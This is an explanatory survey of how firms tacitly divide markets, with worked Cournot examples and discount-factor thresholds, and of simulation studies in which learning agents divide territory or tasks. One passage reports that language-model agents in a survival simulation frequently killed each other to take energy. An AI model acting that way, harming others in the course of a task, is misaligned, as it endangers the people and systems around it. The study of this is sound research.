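Firms that compete by choosing how much to produce, and that adjust to each other without looking ahead, gradually stop dividing the market. If firm 1 starts by making 60 units of product A and firm 2 makes none, firm 2's best response is to make 20. Firm 1 then cuts back to 50, firm 2 goes up to 25, firm 1 cuts back to 47.5, and firm 2 goes up to 26.25. These outputs are already close to the competitive ones. Lin and colleagues calculated their competitive benchmark in much the same way, by having the firms respond to each other until their outputs stopped changing.

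In the two-patch game, a small difference between the foragers kept growing. Here, when one firm changes its output, its rival changes its own by half as much in the opposite direction, so differences shrink. The learning dynamics that separate foragers therefore do not explain why firms with these costs would each sell only one product. If each firm does sell only one, at least one of them must be giving up a profit it could make today.

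### What keeps a firm out

Suppose the firms have divided the products and firm 2 secretly enters product A for one round. Firm 1 is producing 60 units, so firm 2's best output is 20. The price falls to 60, and firm 2 earns a profit of 10 on each unit, or 200 in total. It still earns its usual 1,800 on product B that round.

If firm 1 then stops staying out of product B, and the two compete in both products from then on, firm 2 earns 1,444 a round instead of 1,800. Its one-time gain of 200 costs it 356 in every later round. Whether entry pays depends on how much the firm cares about later rounds. Economists express this as a *discount factor* $\delta$, the value today of one unit of profit a round from now. Staying out is worthwhile if

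$$200\le 356\,(\delta+\delta^2+\delta^3+\dots)=356\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which holds when $\delta$ is at least 0.36.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, explains that retaliation must cost the intruder enough to deter it, and that the firms must want to carry it out when the time comes. A return to competition meets the second condition, because competing is each firm's best response to a rival that competes. Economists call the result *tacit* collusion because each firm only has to expect this reaction, and neither has to make a threat or a promise.

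A threshold of 0.36 is very low. If the discount factor reflects only an interest rate $R$ per round, it equals $1/(1+R)$, so the division would break down only at interest rates above 178% per round. When rounds are weeks or months, nearly any firm is patient enough to maintain the division. The threshold is more useful for comparing forms of collusion, since a form with a lower threshold can withstand more impatience, slower detection and more doubt about whether the market will last.

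Firms that meet the threshold may still compete rather than divide the market. Competing in every round remains an equilibrium however patient they are, and Ivaldi and colleagues point out that theory does not predict which equilibrium an industry will reach.

### Division compared with sharing each product

Firms can also collude without dividing the market, if both sell every product but limit their output. Suppose all unit costs are 50. A monopolist would make 50 units of each product and charge 75. The firms can earn monopoly profits if each takes one product, or if each makes 25 units of both products. Either way, a firm earns 1,250 a round, compared with 1,111 under competition, so a firm that breaks the arrangement loses 139 in every later round.

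The temptation to cheat is very different, however. A firm that enters its rival's product gains 313. A firm that cheats on the sharing arrangement raises its output of each product from 25 to 37.5 and gains 78 on each, or 156 in total. The thresholds are

$$\frac{313}{313+139}\approx 0.69\quad\text{for division},\qquad \frac{156}{156+139}\approx 0.53\quad\text{for sharing}.$$

Division is thus the harder form of collusion to sustain when costs are equal, but a small cost difference can reverse this. With costs of 40 and 50, division has a threshold of 0.36, while an even split of both products at a price of 70 has a threshold of 0.69. Each firm also earns less under the even split, 1,500 a round compared with 1,800 under division, because the higher-cost firm produces half of the output.

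Even with equal costs, firms may prefer to divide markets, partly because cheating is then easier to see. When a firm cheats on a sharing arrangement, the price drops from 75 to 68.75, and its rival may not be able to tell this from a dip in demand. Under a division, any sale by a rival in a firm's market is a breach. The economist George Norman likewise notes that when firms agree to stay out of each other's markets, a breach is easy to observe.

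Firms that divide a market also have less to coordinate. Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, note that such a cartel has no interest in what a firm does inside its own market. Each firm can charge any price there, so the firms don't have to coordinate on a common price or a set of quotas, which would be difficult without talking.

The firms still have to work out who gets which product. For the foragers, both assignments were equally good. With costs of 40 and 50, only one assignment can last, because if each firm took the product it makes at 50, it would earn 1,250 a round, less than the 1,444 it earns by competing. But with costs of 49 and 50, which Lin and colleagues also tried, both assignments can last. The threshold is 0.64 if each firm takes the product it makes at 49, and 0.75 if each takes the one it makes at 50.

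#### Fixed costs

Belleflamme and Bloch (2008), in *Sustainable collusion on separate markets*, add a fixed cost for serving each market, such as the cost of running a local sales office. They find that two Cournot firms can sustain production quotas more easily when this cost is small, and market sharing more easily when it is large. A firm that stays out of its rival's market saves the fixed cost of serving it.

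In the equal-cost example, the switch comes at a fixed cost of about 74 per product per round. Above a fixed cost of 313, an intruder loses money even in the round when it surprises its rival, so the division needs no threat of retaliation and is a convention much like the foragers'. But up to 556, two firms that already sell both products can also profitably keep doing so. Which pattern they end up in may depend on how they started.

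#### When the rival sees entry coming

The analysis so far assumes that the entrant takes its rival by surprise. Byford and Gans also study firms that must set up in a market before they can sell there, so the incumbent notices in time to adjust. When firms compete on quantity, this makes entry more attractive. With costs of 50, the incumbent cuts its output from 50 to 33.3, and the entrant earns 556 instead of 313. The threshold for division rises from 0.69 to 0.80.

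When firms compete on price, an early warning of entry has the opposite effect. The incumbent cuts its price before the entrant arrives, and with identical goods and equal costs the entrant earns almost nothing. Division is then stable at almost any discount factor. Two firms that share a market at a high price still need a discount factor of at least 0.5, because either can undercut the other without warning and take all the buyers. Division is therefore harder to sustain than sharing only when competition is fairly mild, since fiercer competition after entry gives a firm less reason to enter.

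#### Mistakes and shorter punishments

Permanent retaliation is a poor plan if firms sometimes enter a market by mistake, because a single mistake would end the division for good. Byford and Gans give the example of an overzealous manager who doesn't know that the firm is supposed to stay out.

A shorter punishment may be enough. With costs of 40 and 50, a surprise intruder gains 200 from entering and loses 356 in one round of competition, so firms with a discount factor of at least 0.56 can go back to the division after one round. With equal costs, the intruder gains 313 and loses 139 per round of competition, so the punishment has to last at least three rounds.

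A firm that operates in many markets can also respond to an intrusion in proportion. If a rival enters a few of its markets, the firm enters a matching share of the rival's markets for one round and then withdraws. Byford and Gans show that this gives higher expected profits than entering all of the rival's markets, and is at least as stable. A market division may therefore still be in force after a small intrusion and a small, brief counter-intrusion.

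Firms may also do better by not dividing the market. *Poaching in collusion* (2025) analyses firms that can charge nearby and distant customers different prices. If the extra cost of reaching distant customers is low enough, the firms earn the most when each serves both sides of the market at collusive prices. This arrangement is also easier to sustain than a division. In some cases, dividing the market earns them less than competing for all of it. A regulator who looked only for separate territories would miss this kind of collusion.

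### When a division saves more than it costs

Division lowered total surplus by 89 in the example with costs of 40 and 50. When the high-cost firm leaves a product, the low-cost firm replaces half of the lost output at a lower cost, which raises surplus, but nobody makes the other half, which lowers surplus by more.

Firm 2 was making 26.7 units of product A. After it leaves, firm 1 makes 13.3 of those units at a cost of 40 each instead of 50, which saves 133. Nobody makes the other 13.3 units, which were worth an average of 66.7 each to buyers and cost 50 each to make, so losing them removes 222 of value. The net loss is 89.

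If the higher cost is 60 instead of 50, the high-cost firm makes only 13.3 units under competition. The low-cost firm makes 6.7 of these instead and saves 20 on each, again 133 in total. The other 6.7 units are no longer made. They were worth about 68.3 each and cost 60, so the loss is only 56, and total surplus rises by 78. Buyers still lose 211 because the price rises from 66.7 to 70.

For the general case, let the lower cost stay at 40 and let the higher cost be $40+g$. Under competition the low-cost firm makes $40+\tfrac{2g}{3}$ units and the high-cost firm makes $40-\tfrac{4g}{3}$. Subtracting total surplus under division from total surplus under competition gives

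$$W_{\text{competition}}-W_{\text{division}}=\frac{(11g-150)(g-30)}{9}.$$

This is positive when $g$ is below $150/11\approx 13.6$ and negative between 13.6 and 30. There are three cases:

- With a gap below about 13.6, division lowers total surplus.
- With a gap between about 13.6 and 30, it raises total surplus, but buyers still lose.
- With a gap of 30 or more, the high-cost firm stays out even under competition, because its unit cost is at least 70, the price a monopolist with a cost of 40 would charge. Finding one seller per product is then no evidence of collusion.

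| Higher cost | Change for buyers | Change for firms | Change in total surplus | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −700 | +200 | −500 | 0.69 |
| 50 | −444 | +356 | −89 | 0.36 |
| 60 | −211 | +289 | +78 | 0.15 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The changes are measured per product and round, relative to competition in quantities. In this model, division becomes easier to sustain and less harmful to buyers as the gap grows, so the collusive divisions that would hurt buyers most are also the most likely to break down.

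The gains from division in the middle range depend on the alternative. If firms with costs of 40 and 60 competed on price, the low-cost firm would supply all the output without any collusion, at a price just under 60. Total surplus would be 3,200, compared with 2,700 under division.

### Home territories and transport costs

Products A and B could also be two towns, with every figure in the example unchanged. Suppose each firm has its factory in a different town, makes the good for 40 a unit, and pays 10 a unit to ship it to the other town. Lin and colleagues mention proximity to marketplaces as one possible source of the cost difference in their experiment.

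High transport costs can keep firms in their home territories without collusion. If shipping costs 35 a unit, each firm sells only in its own town and charges 70, whether or not it considers retaliation. Sales records from such an industry would look just like those of a cartel that had divided the two towns.

An outsider could tell the two apart after a change in costs. If a new road cut the cost of shipping from 35 to 10, firms that compete in quantities would each start selling 26.7 units in the other's town, and prices would fall to 63.3. Firms that still sold only at home and charged 70 would be passing up a profit of 200 in the first round, and the threat of retaliation would be one plausible reason. But firms that compete in prices would also keep selling only at home, at a price of about 50, so the outsider would need to know both who sells where and what buyers pay.

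### Contact across several markets

In the example, a firm that enters one market risks its profit in another. The economist Corwin Edwards (1955), in *Conglomerate Bigness as a Source of Power*, described this situation among large American companies. Such companies meet in many markets, so an attack in one brings a small gain and risks retaliation in all the others. Edwards concluded that they have an incentive to "live and let live". They may decline to make a product that another large company developed, or turn away that company's important customers. Economists later called such arrangements *spheres of influence*.

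According to Edwards, large companies don't show small firms the same consideration, because they can hurt a small local rival without risking much harm in return. Mutual restraint should therefore be most common between firms that can do each other similar damage. Edwards gave examples but admitted having no way to measure how frequent or important the behaviour was. In a comment published with the chapter, George Stocking objected that the small number of sellers in a market mattered, not the absolute size of the companies, and that existing theory already covered the division of markets.

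Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, worked out when contact in several markets makes collusion easier. They found that it makes no difference when the firms are identical and so are the markets, because an additional market raises the gain from cheating and the punishment in the same proportion. In the equal-cost example, a firm that cheats on the sharing arrangement for one product gains 78 and then loses 69 a round. If it cheats on both products and is punished in both, it gains 156 and then loses 139 a round. The threshold is 0.53 in both cases.

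Contact does help when firms or markets differ. Suppose firm 1 makes product A at a cost of 40 and firm 2 at a cost of 50. If A were the only product, firm 2 would never agree to stay out of it, because it would give up 356 a round and get nothing in return. If there is also a product B for which the costs are reversed, firm 1's absence from B is worth 711 a round to firm 2, which more than makes up for the loss. Linking the products can therefore give each firm the product it makes more cheaply.

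Firms can also use a market where they collude easily to sustain collusion in another where it is harder. *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information* (Thomas, 1998) gives an example with price competition. Two firms can collude in one market if their discount factor $\delta$ is at least $\tfrac12$. In another, where the future counts for less, the condition is $\delta^2\ge\tfrac12$, so $\delta$ must be at least 0.707. If cheating in either market ends collusion in both, the firms only need to meet the sum of the two conditions, $\delta+\delta^2\ge 1$, which holds when $\delta$ is at least 0.618. If $\delta$ is 0.65, they can collude in the second market only because they also meet in the first.

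The markets need not have the same firms. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two firms that are alone in one market and face a third competitor in another. Taken separately, the first market needs a discount factor of at least 1/2 to sustain collusion, and the second needs at least 2/3. At 0.6, which is too low for the second market alone, the two firms can still sustain collusion in both by leaving the third firm 40% of the second market and taking 30% each. The larger share gives the third firm enough reason to collude, and the other two accept smaller shares because they have more to lose in the market they share alone.

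#### Two limits of these results

The finding that multimarket contact makes no difference when markets are identical assumes that a firm values every unit of profit equally. Spagnolo (1999), in *Multimarket Contact, Concavity and Collusion*, argues that taxes, managers' incentives and imperfect financial markets tend to make additional profit worth less to a firm the more it already earns. Losing collusive profits in two markets at once is then more than twice as bad for the firm as losing them in one, while the gain from cheating in both is worth less than twice the gain from cheating in one. When additional profit is worth less in this way, multimarket contact always makes collusion easier.

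The other limit is that firms often can't see what their rivals are doing. Suppose two firms respond to any unexplained fall in sales by going back to competition for good, and demand in each of two markets has a one-in-four chance of falling by itself. If the firms treat the markets separately, Thomas calculates, collusion survives in both with a probability of 9/16, in exactly one with 6/16 and in neither with 1/16. If they link the markets, so that a fall in sales in one ends collusion in both, collusion still survives in both with a probability of 9/16 but fails in both with 7/16.

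Thomas describes this strategy as too simple, and more careful ones do better. In the full model, firms only sometimes gain by linking markets. A fall in demand can look like secret price-cutting, but dividing into separate markets avoids much of this problem because a fall in demand doesn't put a rival's goods on the shelves.

### Networks of market-sharing agreements

With more than two firms, a pair that stays out of each other's markets also benefits the other firms that sell there. Belleflamme and Bloch (2004) analyse this problem in *Market sharing agreements and collusive networks*. Each firm has a home territory, and any two firms can promise to stay out of each other's. These promises form a network. Belleflamme and Bloch assume that firms keep their promises and analyse which ones they want to make and maintain.

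In the equal-cost example with three firms and three home markets, each firm earns 313 in every market if all three sell everywhere. Suppose firms 1 and 2 agree to stay out of each other's home market. Each then competes only with firm 3 at home and earns 556 there, a gain of 243, but loses the 313 it earned in the other's market. Both are worse off, while firm 3, which is not part of the agreement, gains 243 in each of the two markets.

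If all three firms sell only in their home markets, however, each earns 1,250, compared with 938 when all of them sell everywhere. A firm that ends its agreement with one of the others gains 556 in that firm's market but loses 694 at home, so an alliance of all three is stable, unlike an alliance of two.

Belleflamme and Bloch find that a similar pattern holds generally when firms and markets are symmetric. Stable networks consist of groups larger than a minimum size, in which every firm has an agreement with every other member. These networks typically contain fewer agreements than would be best for the industry, but more than would be best for society. Belleflamme and Bloch also show that if firms or markets differ, some members of a group may have no agreement with each other, and there may be fewer agreements than would be best for society. There can be too few for society only if some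 agreements raise total surplus, as the division between producers with costs of 40 and 60 did.

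## Simulation experiments on territory

Simulated agents can end up in separate regions through avoidance or exclusion. In *avoidance*, an agent stays out of a crowded place because it would find less food there, as the two foragers do with their patches. In *exclusion*, an agent defends a place against others that would gain by entering. A map of where each agent spends its time can look the same in both cases. But avoidance tends to even out the agents' earnings, while an agent that keeps others out can earn far more than they do.

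### Exclusion by force in a shared orchard

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied exclusion with twelve agents in a grid world full of apples. Each agent earned a reward only for the apples it ate itself. The agents all learned at the same time through *deep Q-learning*, in which each agent's neural network learns to estimate the future reward from each action. An agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one.

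Apples grow back faster near other apples. At each step, the chance that a new apple appears in an empty spot depends on how many there are within two squares:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never regrows |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

An agent that leaves some apples uneaten is the only one that gives up food by doing so, but any of the twelve agents can eat the apples that grow back. An agent that trained alone on a small map didn't have this problem and learned a nearly optimal way to harvest without running out.

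Each agent also has a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A hit, or *tag*, earns no reward in itself, and aiming takes time that the agent could spend eating.

On an open map, the group went through three phases. In the first, which Perolat and colleagues call "naïvety", the agents wandered about and ate the apples they came across. Apples stayed plentiful, and the agents almost stopped using the beam. This phase lasted roughly 900 episodes of 1,000 steps each. In the second, "tragedy", the agents were so good at finding apples that they stripped the map about halfway through an episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had acted at random.

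The third phase, "maturity", began around episode 1,500. The agents learned to tag rivals when apples were scarce, which left more for themselves, and gradually began tagging when apples were plentiful too. The harvest recovered and ended slightly above its original level.

The beam saved the apples by reducing the number of agents eating them. One hit removes an agent from the map for 2.5% of an episode. If every agent were hit ten times, each would miss a quarter of the episode, and on average only nine of the twelve would be left. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode.

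To see whether a territory would form, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents use the beam. That agent learned to keep the others out of one area, such as the lower left corner of the map. Across repeated runs, the agent with the beam moved over a smaller part of the map than the others and collected more apples. It generally left enough apples in its territory for new ones to grow, while the other eleven agents used up most of the apples elsewhere.

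One agent excluded the others by force, using a weapon that the researchers had given only to it. The experiment shows that an agent with such an advantage can learn to hold territory by trial and error, but not that equally equipped agents will divide a map. The other eleven agents did not divide the area left to them. The researchers measured an agent's range by the variance of its position, which shows how widely it moved but not whether it shared the area with others.

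They also compared groups with different numbers of taggers and non-taggers, using policies from late in training. An agent earned more as a tagger whatever the others did, so the only equilibrium was for everyone to tag. But the group as a whole collected the most apples when seven members did not tag.

#### Walls and lasting inequality

In another experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and the researchers varied how easy it was to defend a region. One map had four walled regions with one entrance each. A second had the same walls, but apples grew closer together in the top left region, so they regrew faster. A third had two extra entrances to each region, and a fourth had no interior walls.

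Rewards were more unequal on the two maps with single entrances. An agent that learned early to guard a region could take most of the reward for a long time. Some inequality was unavoidable if single agents held regions, since four owners would leave eight agents without a region.

To see whether early winners stayed ahead, the researchers followed the agent that had earned the most in the first 1,000 episodes. Its lead lasted only on the map with a richer region. The lead eventually disappeared on the map with equal regions, and there was no lasting lead on the two more open maps. A likely explanation is that a slow learner could still take over an equally good region when the regions were equal, whereas only one agent at a time could control the rich region. Chance may also have played a part, because the top earner in one period often does less well in the next.

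### Separate regions in Neural MMO

Suarez, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Neural MMO*, found that agents separated in a world modelled on online role-playing games. The agents earned one point for each step they survived and nothing for eating, fighting or being different. To survive, they had to find water, which never ran out, and food, which took an average of 40 steps to recover on an empty tile.

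The researchers divided the agents into *populations* of up to 16. Agents in the same population shared a neural network, and each population's network had separate weights. When there was only one population on a single fixed map, it tended to follow one long path deep into the territory. As the number of populations rose to eight, they took more paths, which were shorter, and increasingly kept to different regions. Agents started at random points along the edge of the map, so their starting positions probably don't explain the split.

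The evidence consists of *visitation maps*, which show in colour where each population went. Suarez and colleagues give no figure for how much the regions overlapped. The maps alone also can't show that the populations were responding to each other, because populations whose networks start with different weights may learn different routes even when trained separately. The paper reports no comparison with populations trained alone.

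Other results do suggest that the agents avoided each other. The researchers calculated how an agent's estimate of its remaining lifetime changed with the position of a second agent. Within minutes of training, the estimates formed a "bulls eye" pattern of avoidance around the agent. But the agents may have been avoiding attack rather than the loss of food. At close range, a single blow did ten points of damage, equal to an agent's starting health, so the agent that struck first won.

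Each region belonged to a network, not an individual, and up to 16 agents with the same network could crowd into it. Suarez and colleagues suggest that agents cannot outcompete others with the same weights, so a population looks for an area that can feed all its members. They also report that the regions formed only if the map was large and rich enough and meeting other agents was harmful. When agents sometimes had a reason to fight, the maps of territory were much noisier.

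*Neural MMO v1.3* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2020) presents the same early experiments again, with a map for 32 populations. At that number, the populations had run out of distinct routes, and adding more no longer increased the separation.

### Borders among equals in Melting Pot

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) presents more than 50 simulated worlds, including the Territory games. In these games, all players have the same weapon and claim walls by painting them in their own colour. Once the paint has dried for 25 steps, each wall has a 1% chance per step of giving its owner a reward, so a player with 20 dry walls gets a reward every five steps on average.

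Players can also fire a beam. Two hits destroy a wall or remove a player for the rest of the episode, and a removed player's walls become free for others to claim. Attacking a neighbour can therefore make its whole territory available, but a fight may also destroy walls that nobody can replace.

There are three versions of the game:

- In *Rooms*, nine players start in separate rooms. A peaceful division is easy to find, but the layout suggests it, so it isn't fully spontaneous.
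- In *Open*, nine players start close together, at some distance from the walls.
- In *Inside Out*, five players start around the edge of a maze and work their way inward. The maze changes every episode, so they can't memorize a fixed set of borders and have to settle them each time without talking.

After training, the agents can no longer learn, and they meet players they have never encountered. One of these outsiders is an aggressor that trained alongside players given a bonus for using their beams. It often invades its neighbours' territory and claims their walls. Agapiou and colleagues write that the residents should defend themselves or, in Open and Inside Out, possibly flee to unclaimed walls.

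In Rooms, one invasion can lead to others. A player that leaves its room to invade, or to fight off an invader, leaves its own walls unguarded, so its neighbours gain by moving in. A division that works well among players who trained together may therefore depend on all of them staying in their own rooms.

In another test, an outside player does nothing, and any neighbour can remove it and take its space. The neighbour that does so may end up with more walls than it can defend and so tempt others to attack. These accounts of how residents should or might respond are the designers' expectations, not measurements of trained agents' behaviour.

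### Later work with robots and language models

The more recent studies of agents in shared spaces address different questions, and none repeats the experiment with a single armed agent. In some, the agents deal with crowding by waiting instead of dividing the space.

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, which also found the split between cleaners and eaters, placed seven language-model agents among six apple patches. A patch died permanently once its last apple was gone. Before training, the agents emptied all six patches by about step 200. After training, about two and a half patches survived until step 400, because roughly two agents harvested while the rest waited. The study reports no division of the patches among the agents, who had little reason to claim one because all seven shared a single reward.

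In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025), simulated diggers also learned to sometimes stay idle, which prevented traffic jams. They exchanged no explicit messages but could react to traces that others left in the environment.

Language model agents have also formed groups that keep to different places, though in simulations where they can talk to each other. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put up to 60 agents in a grid with two food-rich areas. The agents gathered around both areas, as expected. GPT-4.1-mini agents then mostly stayed put, while GPT-4o agents kept roaming even when they had enough to eat.

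The agents could kill each other and take their victims' energy. In separate trials with two hungry agents and no food, GPT-4o attacked 83% of the time, but only 17% when the prompt described the situation as a game. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few trials per model. These attacks are not evidence of territorial behavior, because there was no food to defend.

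The language-model agents in *TerraLingua* (2026) live in a similar world with scarce food and limited lifespans, and developed cooperative norms and a division of labour. But they can send messages and leave texts for later agents, so they may have reached these arrangements by discussing them.

Robots can also divide territory by following rules that people wrote. *Distributed Algorithm with Emergent Area Partitioning and Base Station's Situation Awareness* (2026) describes a patrol method in which no rule assigns areas in advance. In one example, two robots stayed near the base and delivered reports, while two others explored farther away and handed over their reporting duties when they met the first pair. Some robots later changed roles, so the robots' patrol areas differed little over the whole mission. A division that appears in visitation maps of a short period can therefore disappear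 in maps of a longer one.

*Accelerating Network-Agent Dispersion* (2026) builds exclusion into the rules. Agents wander around a network, and any agent that is alone on an unowned node becomes its owner and stays, so the number of owned nodes never falls. Any other agent that lands on an owned node has to leave at the next step.

Such a rule can have a very large effect. Suppose ten agents each jump to one of ten nodes at random at every step. They would take about 2,750 steps on average to occupy all ten nodes at once without ownership, but only about 15 with it. Here the environment enforces the owner's claim, so no agent has to learn to defend a node.

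### Telling avoidance from exclusion

Ecologists call the outcome of pure avoidance the *ideal free distribution*. According to *Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (2018), every site that the foragers use then gives the same expected payoff, and any other site would give less. If foragers at a site share its food equally, the number at each site is proportional to the food there. In *Evolutionary Dispersal of Ecological Species via Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), learning agents came close to this distribution. When one patch had 500 units of food and the other had 1,000, the richer patch had 2.08 times as many agents.

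As in market entry games, the number of agents at each patch can match the predicted distribution even if no agent has a fixed place. The trained foragers in *Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System* (2025) ranged from settling near one patch to visiting almost all of them. A match also doesn't show that the agents learned, because the swarm in *A learner-free swarm approximates the explore-exploit equilibrium allocation* (2026) comes close to the same distribution by following fixed rules, with no reward or training.

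Removing an agent is more informative. Suppose six foragers avoid crowding by splitting evenly between two patches that yield ten units each, so each forager gets 3.3 units. If one disappears from the right patch, a forager that moved there from the left would still share with two others and get 3.3 units, so none has a reason to move.

Now suppose that one forager holds the right patch by force and eats all ten units, while the other five share the left patch and get two units each. If the owner disappears, the first forager to move in gets ten units, and two or three of the five should end up there. Avoidance could also lead some foragers into a vacated region, because it has become less crowded. Researchers therefore need to compare the number of newcomers with the number expected from crowding alone.

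Several other tests can help:

| Test | Expected under avoidance | Expected under exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Compare what similar agents earn | Roughly equal amounts | Owners of good regions earn more |
| Put a newcomer in an occupied region | It stays if there is enough food | The owner attacks it or drives it out |
| Disable the weapon and continue training | The division remains | Others move into the best regions |

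Training also affects the removal test, because agents with fixed policies may never have seen a neighbouring region without its usual occupant and may stay where they are out of habit. A test from Agapiou and colleagues, in which a trained agent plays among others that do nothing, could reveal this. An agent that can adapt should claim far more walls than usual. If it claims only its normal share, neither crowding nor defence is holding it back at that moment.

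Counting attacks is less reliable. A border can see few attacks because exclusion works. Agents may have learned during training to avoid a dangerous neighbour, and under the owner-intruder convention an intruder leaves without a fight. Frequent attacks, in turn, are not always a defence of territory. In Neural MMO, an attacker takes food and water from its victim, so it may attack for those resources wherever the two meet. In the orchard game, an agent gains nothing from a tag by itself, so repeated tags around one group of apples are much better evidence that the agent is defending them.

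## Simulation experiments on the division of tasks

Agents that share a job can divide it by task instead of by place. One cook can fetch ingredients while another serves, even if both walk all over the kitchen. Tasks often have to be done in a fixed order. Some earn no reward on their own, so whether any agent does them can depend on whether the group shares its rewards.

### How much a second generalist adds

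Suppose two cooks each make whole soups by themselves. If both need the same pot, one has to wait, and the second cook adds less than expected. Mieczkowski and colleagues use this loss to predict when agents will specialize. Their formula adapts Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much faster a program runs on several processors when part of it can run on only one. For two agents,

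$$S=\frac{1}{\sum_i f_i/s_i},$$

where $f_i$ is the share of the total time that step $i$ takes. In the simplest case, $s_i$ is 2 if both agents can do the step at once and 1 if they can't.

If half the work needs the only pot, then

$$S=\frac{1}{0.5/1+0.5/2}\approx 1.33,$$

so a second generalist speeds the job up 1.33 times. With a second pot, $S$ rises to 2. If 80% of the work needs the only pot, it falls to 1.11. The lower $S$ is, the less a pair gains from having both agents do everything, and the more it should specialize.

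The formula assumes that the steps never overlap. In the half-and-half example, though, one cook could use the pot while the other did the rest of the work for the next soup, and then they could swap. They would make twice as many soups as a single cook, just as two perfect specialists would. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover generalists who switch roles. A low $S$ is therefore a reason to expect specialists, but it doesn't prove that they are the best team.

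### Specialists and generalists in 3,200 kitchens

To test the prediction, the researchers built 3,200 Overcooked kitchens from 14 floor plans, with different workstations and five recipes. In each kitchen, they trained a pair of agents with a shared reward, repeated the training five times, and analysed the pair with the highest score.

By the Jensen-Shannon threshold of 0.5, 74.9% of the teams were specialists. Most teams scored near one extreme or the other, with 48.9% above 0.9 and 22.3% below 0.1. Teams tended to specialize less when the work was easier to do in parallel (the correlation between $S$ and specialization was −0.49). Among the workstations, the number of pots mattered most. Specialization averaged 0.77 with one pot and 0.57 with two, while extra bowls or serving stations made no clear difference.

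Using $S$ alone, the researchers could tell specialist from generalist teams with 74.2% accuracy, about the same as always guessing "specialist". The prediction identified most of the generalist teams, but more than half of the teams it labelled as generalists were specialists.

Large kitchens had more specialists even when their bottlenecks were similar. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment in which every kitchen was a five-by-five grid and only the dividers, pots, workstation positions and recipe varied. The correlation strengthened to −0.67, and the model classified 90.9% of teams correctly. Average specialization was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two.

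The second accuracy figure seems to come from a test set of only 11 cases, since the published scores match 10 correct classifications out of 11. With so few cases, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 59% to nearly 100%. The correlation and the large effect of a second pot are stronger evidence that a kitchen's layout influences whether cooks specialize. Neither experiment shows what would happen with individual rewards, under which a cook who only fetched onions might earn nothing.

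### Specialization as a learning shortcut

A third experiment tested whether agents specialize because it is efficient or because it is easier to learn. Mieczkowski and colleagues made kitchens larger without changing the best strategy. For the three-onion soup, that strategy was for both agents to be generalists. In one version, the agents could walk around the added space. In the other, they couldn't reach it, but their networks still had to process a larger image.

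| Kitchen | Three-onion soup: specialization | Three-onion soup: score | One-onion soup: specialization | One-onion soup: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 0.31 | 13.7 | 0.75 | 24.8 |
| Largest, added space open | 0.75 | 6.7 | 1.00 | 24.3 |
| Largest, added space closed off | 0.71 | 6.5 | 0.58 | 26.3 |

In the largest open kitchen, agents making three-onion soup specialized much more and scored less than half as much. A likely reason is that a specialist needs to learn only a few routes and actions, so agents can divide the work by trial and error before either has learned to make a whole soup. Once they rely on each other, neither has much reason to learn the other's part.

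The division of tasks may not have caused the whole drop in score. When the added space was closed off, the score fell just as far, but specialization didn't rise steadily with the size of the kitchen. Larger inputs probably made every strategy harder to learn. For the one-onion soup, agents in the largest open kitchen specialized completely with almost no loss in score.

A stable division among trained agents is therefore weak evidence that dividing the work was efficient. Comparing the agents with a scripted pair of generalists in the same kitchen would test efficiency more directly.

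### When a team earns more by being different

Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, worked out when a team with a shared reward can gain from members that behave differently. Each agent divides one unit of effort among several tasks. One function scores each task based on the agents' efforts on it, and another combines the scores into the team's reward. The gain from diversity is the best reward any team can earn minus the best reward for a team whose members all divide their effort in the same way.

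Suppose two agents share two tasks, and the team's reward is the average of the two task scores. If only the largest effort on each task counts, two specialists that each put all their effort into a different task score 1 on both. Identical agents that split their effort evenly score 0.5 on both, so diversity doubles the reward. But if a task's score is the average effort put into it, both teams score 0.5 on each task, and diversity doesn't raise the reward.

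Specialists generally help when concentrating the same total effort in fewer agents raises a task's score. The exception is when identical agents do best by all putting their full effort into one task. If a task's score rises when agents contribute more equally, a team of identical agents can always do as well as any other team.

Whether agents can split their effort also matters. Neither forager can be on two patches at once, so the two need to behave differently from each other, whereas cooks who can alternate between jobs have less need to.

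The theory concerns the best strategies, which agents may not find through training. Amir and colleagues also trained agents in tag, football and a game of reaching several goals, and the results matched the predicted pattern. The advantage of separate policies disappeared when agents could observe more of their surroundings, because agents with identical networks could then act differently based on what each one saw.

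These results give a reason for diversity but don't show how often it arises by itself. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, controlled how diverse the agents were and found that diverse teams did better when rewards were rare and could recover from repeated disruptions. This is evidence that diversity is useful, but much of the diversity came from the training method.

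### Cleaners and eaters

In Cleanup, agents earn rewards for eating apples but not for cleaning the river, which the apples need to grow. With individual rewards, a cleaner gains only if it later eats some of the apples itself, and any other agent can take them first. A shared reward removes this problem because the cleaner also earns something whenever a teammate eats an apple.

Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, trained teams of different sizes in which each agent learned separately but received an equal share of the team's reward. Teams of two and four did best, with half of the agents cleaning and half picking apples. In the team of four, the two cleaners also divided the river, one taking the top half and the other the bottom. A team of three had two cleaners and only one picker, and earned slightly less per agent.

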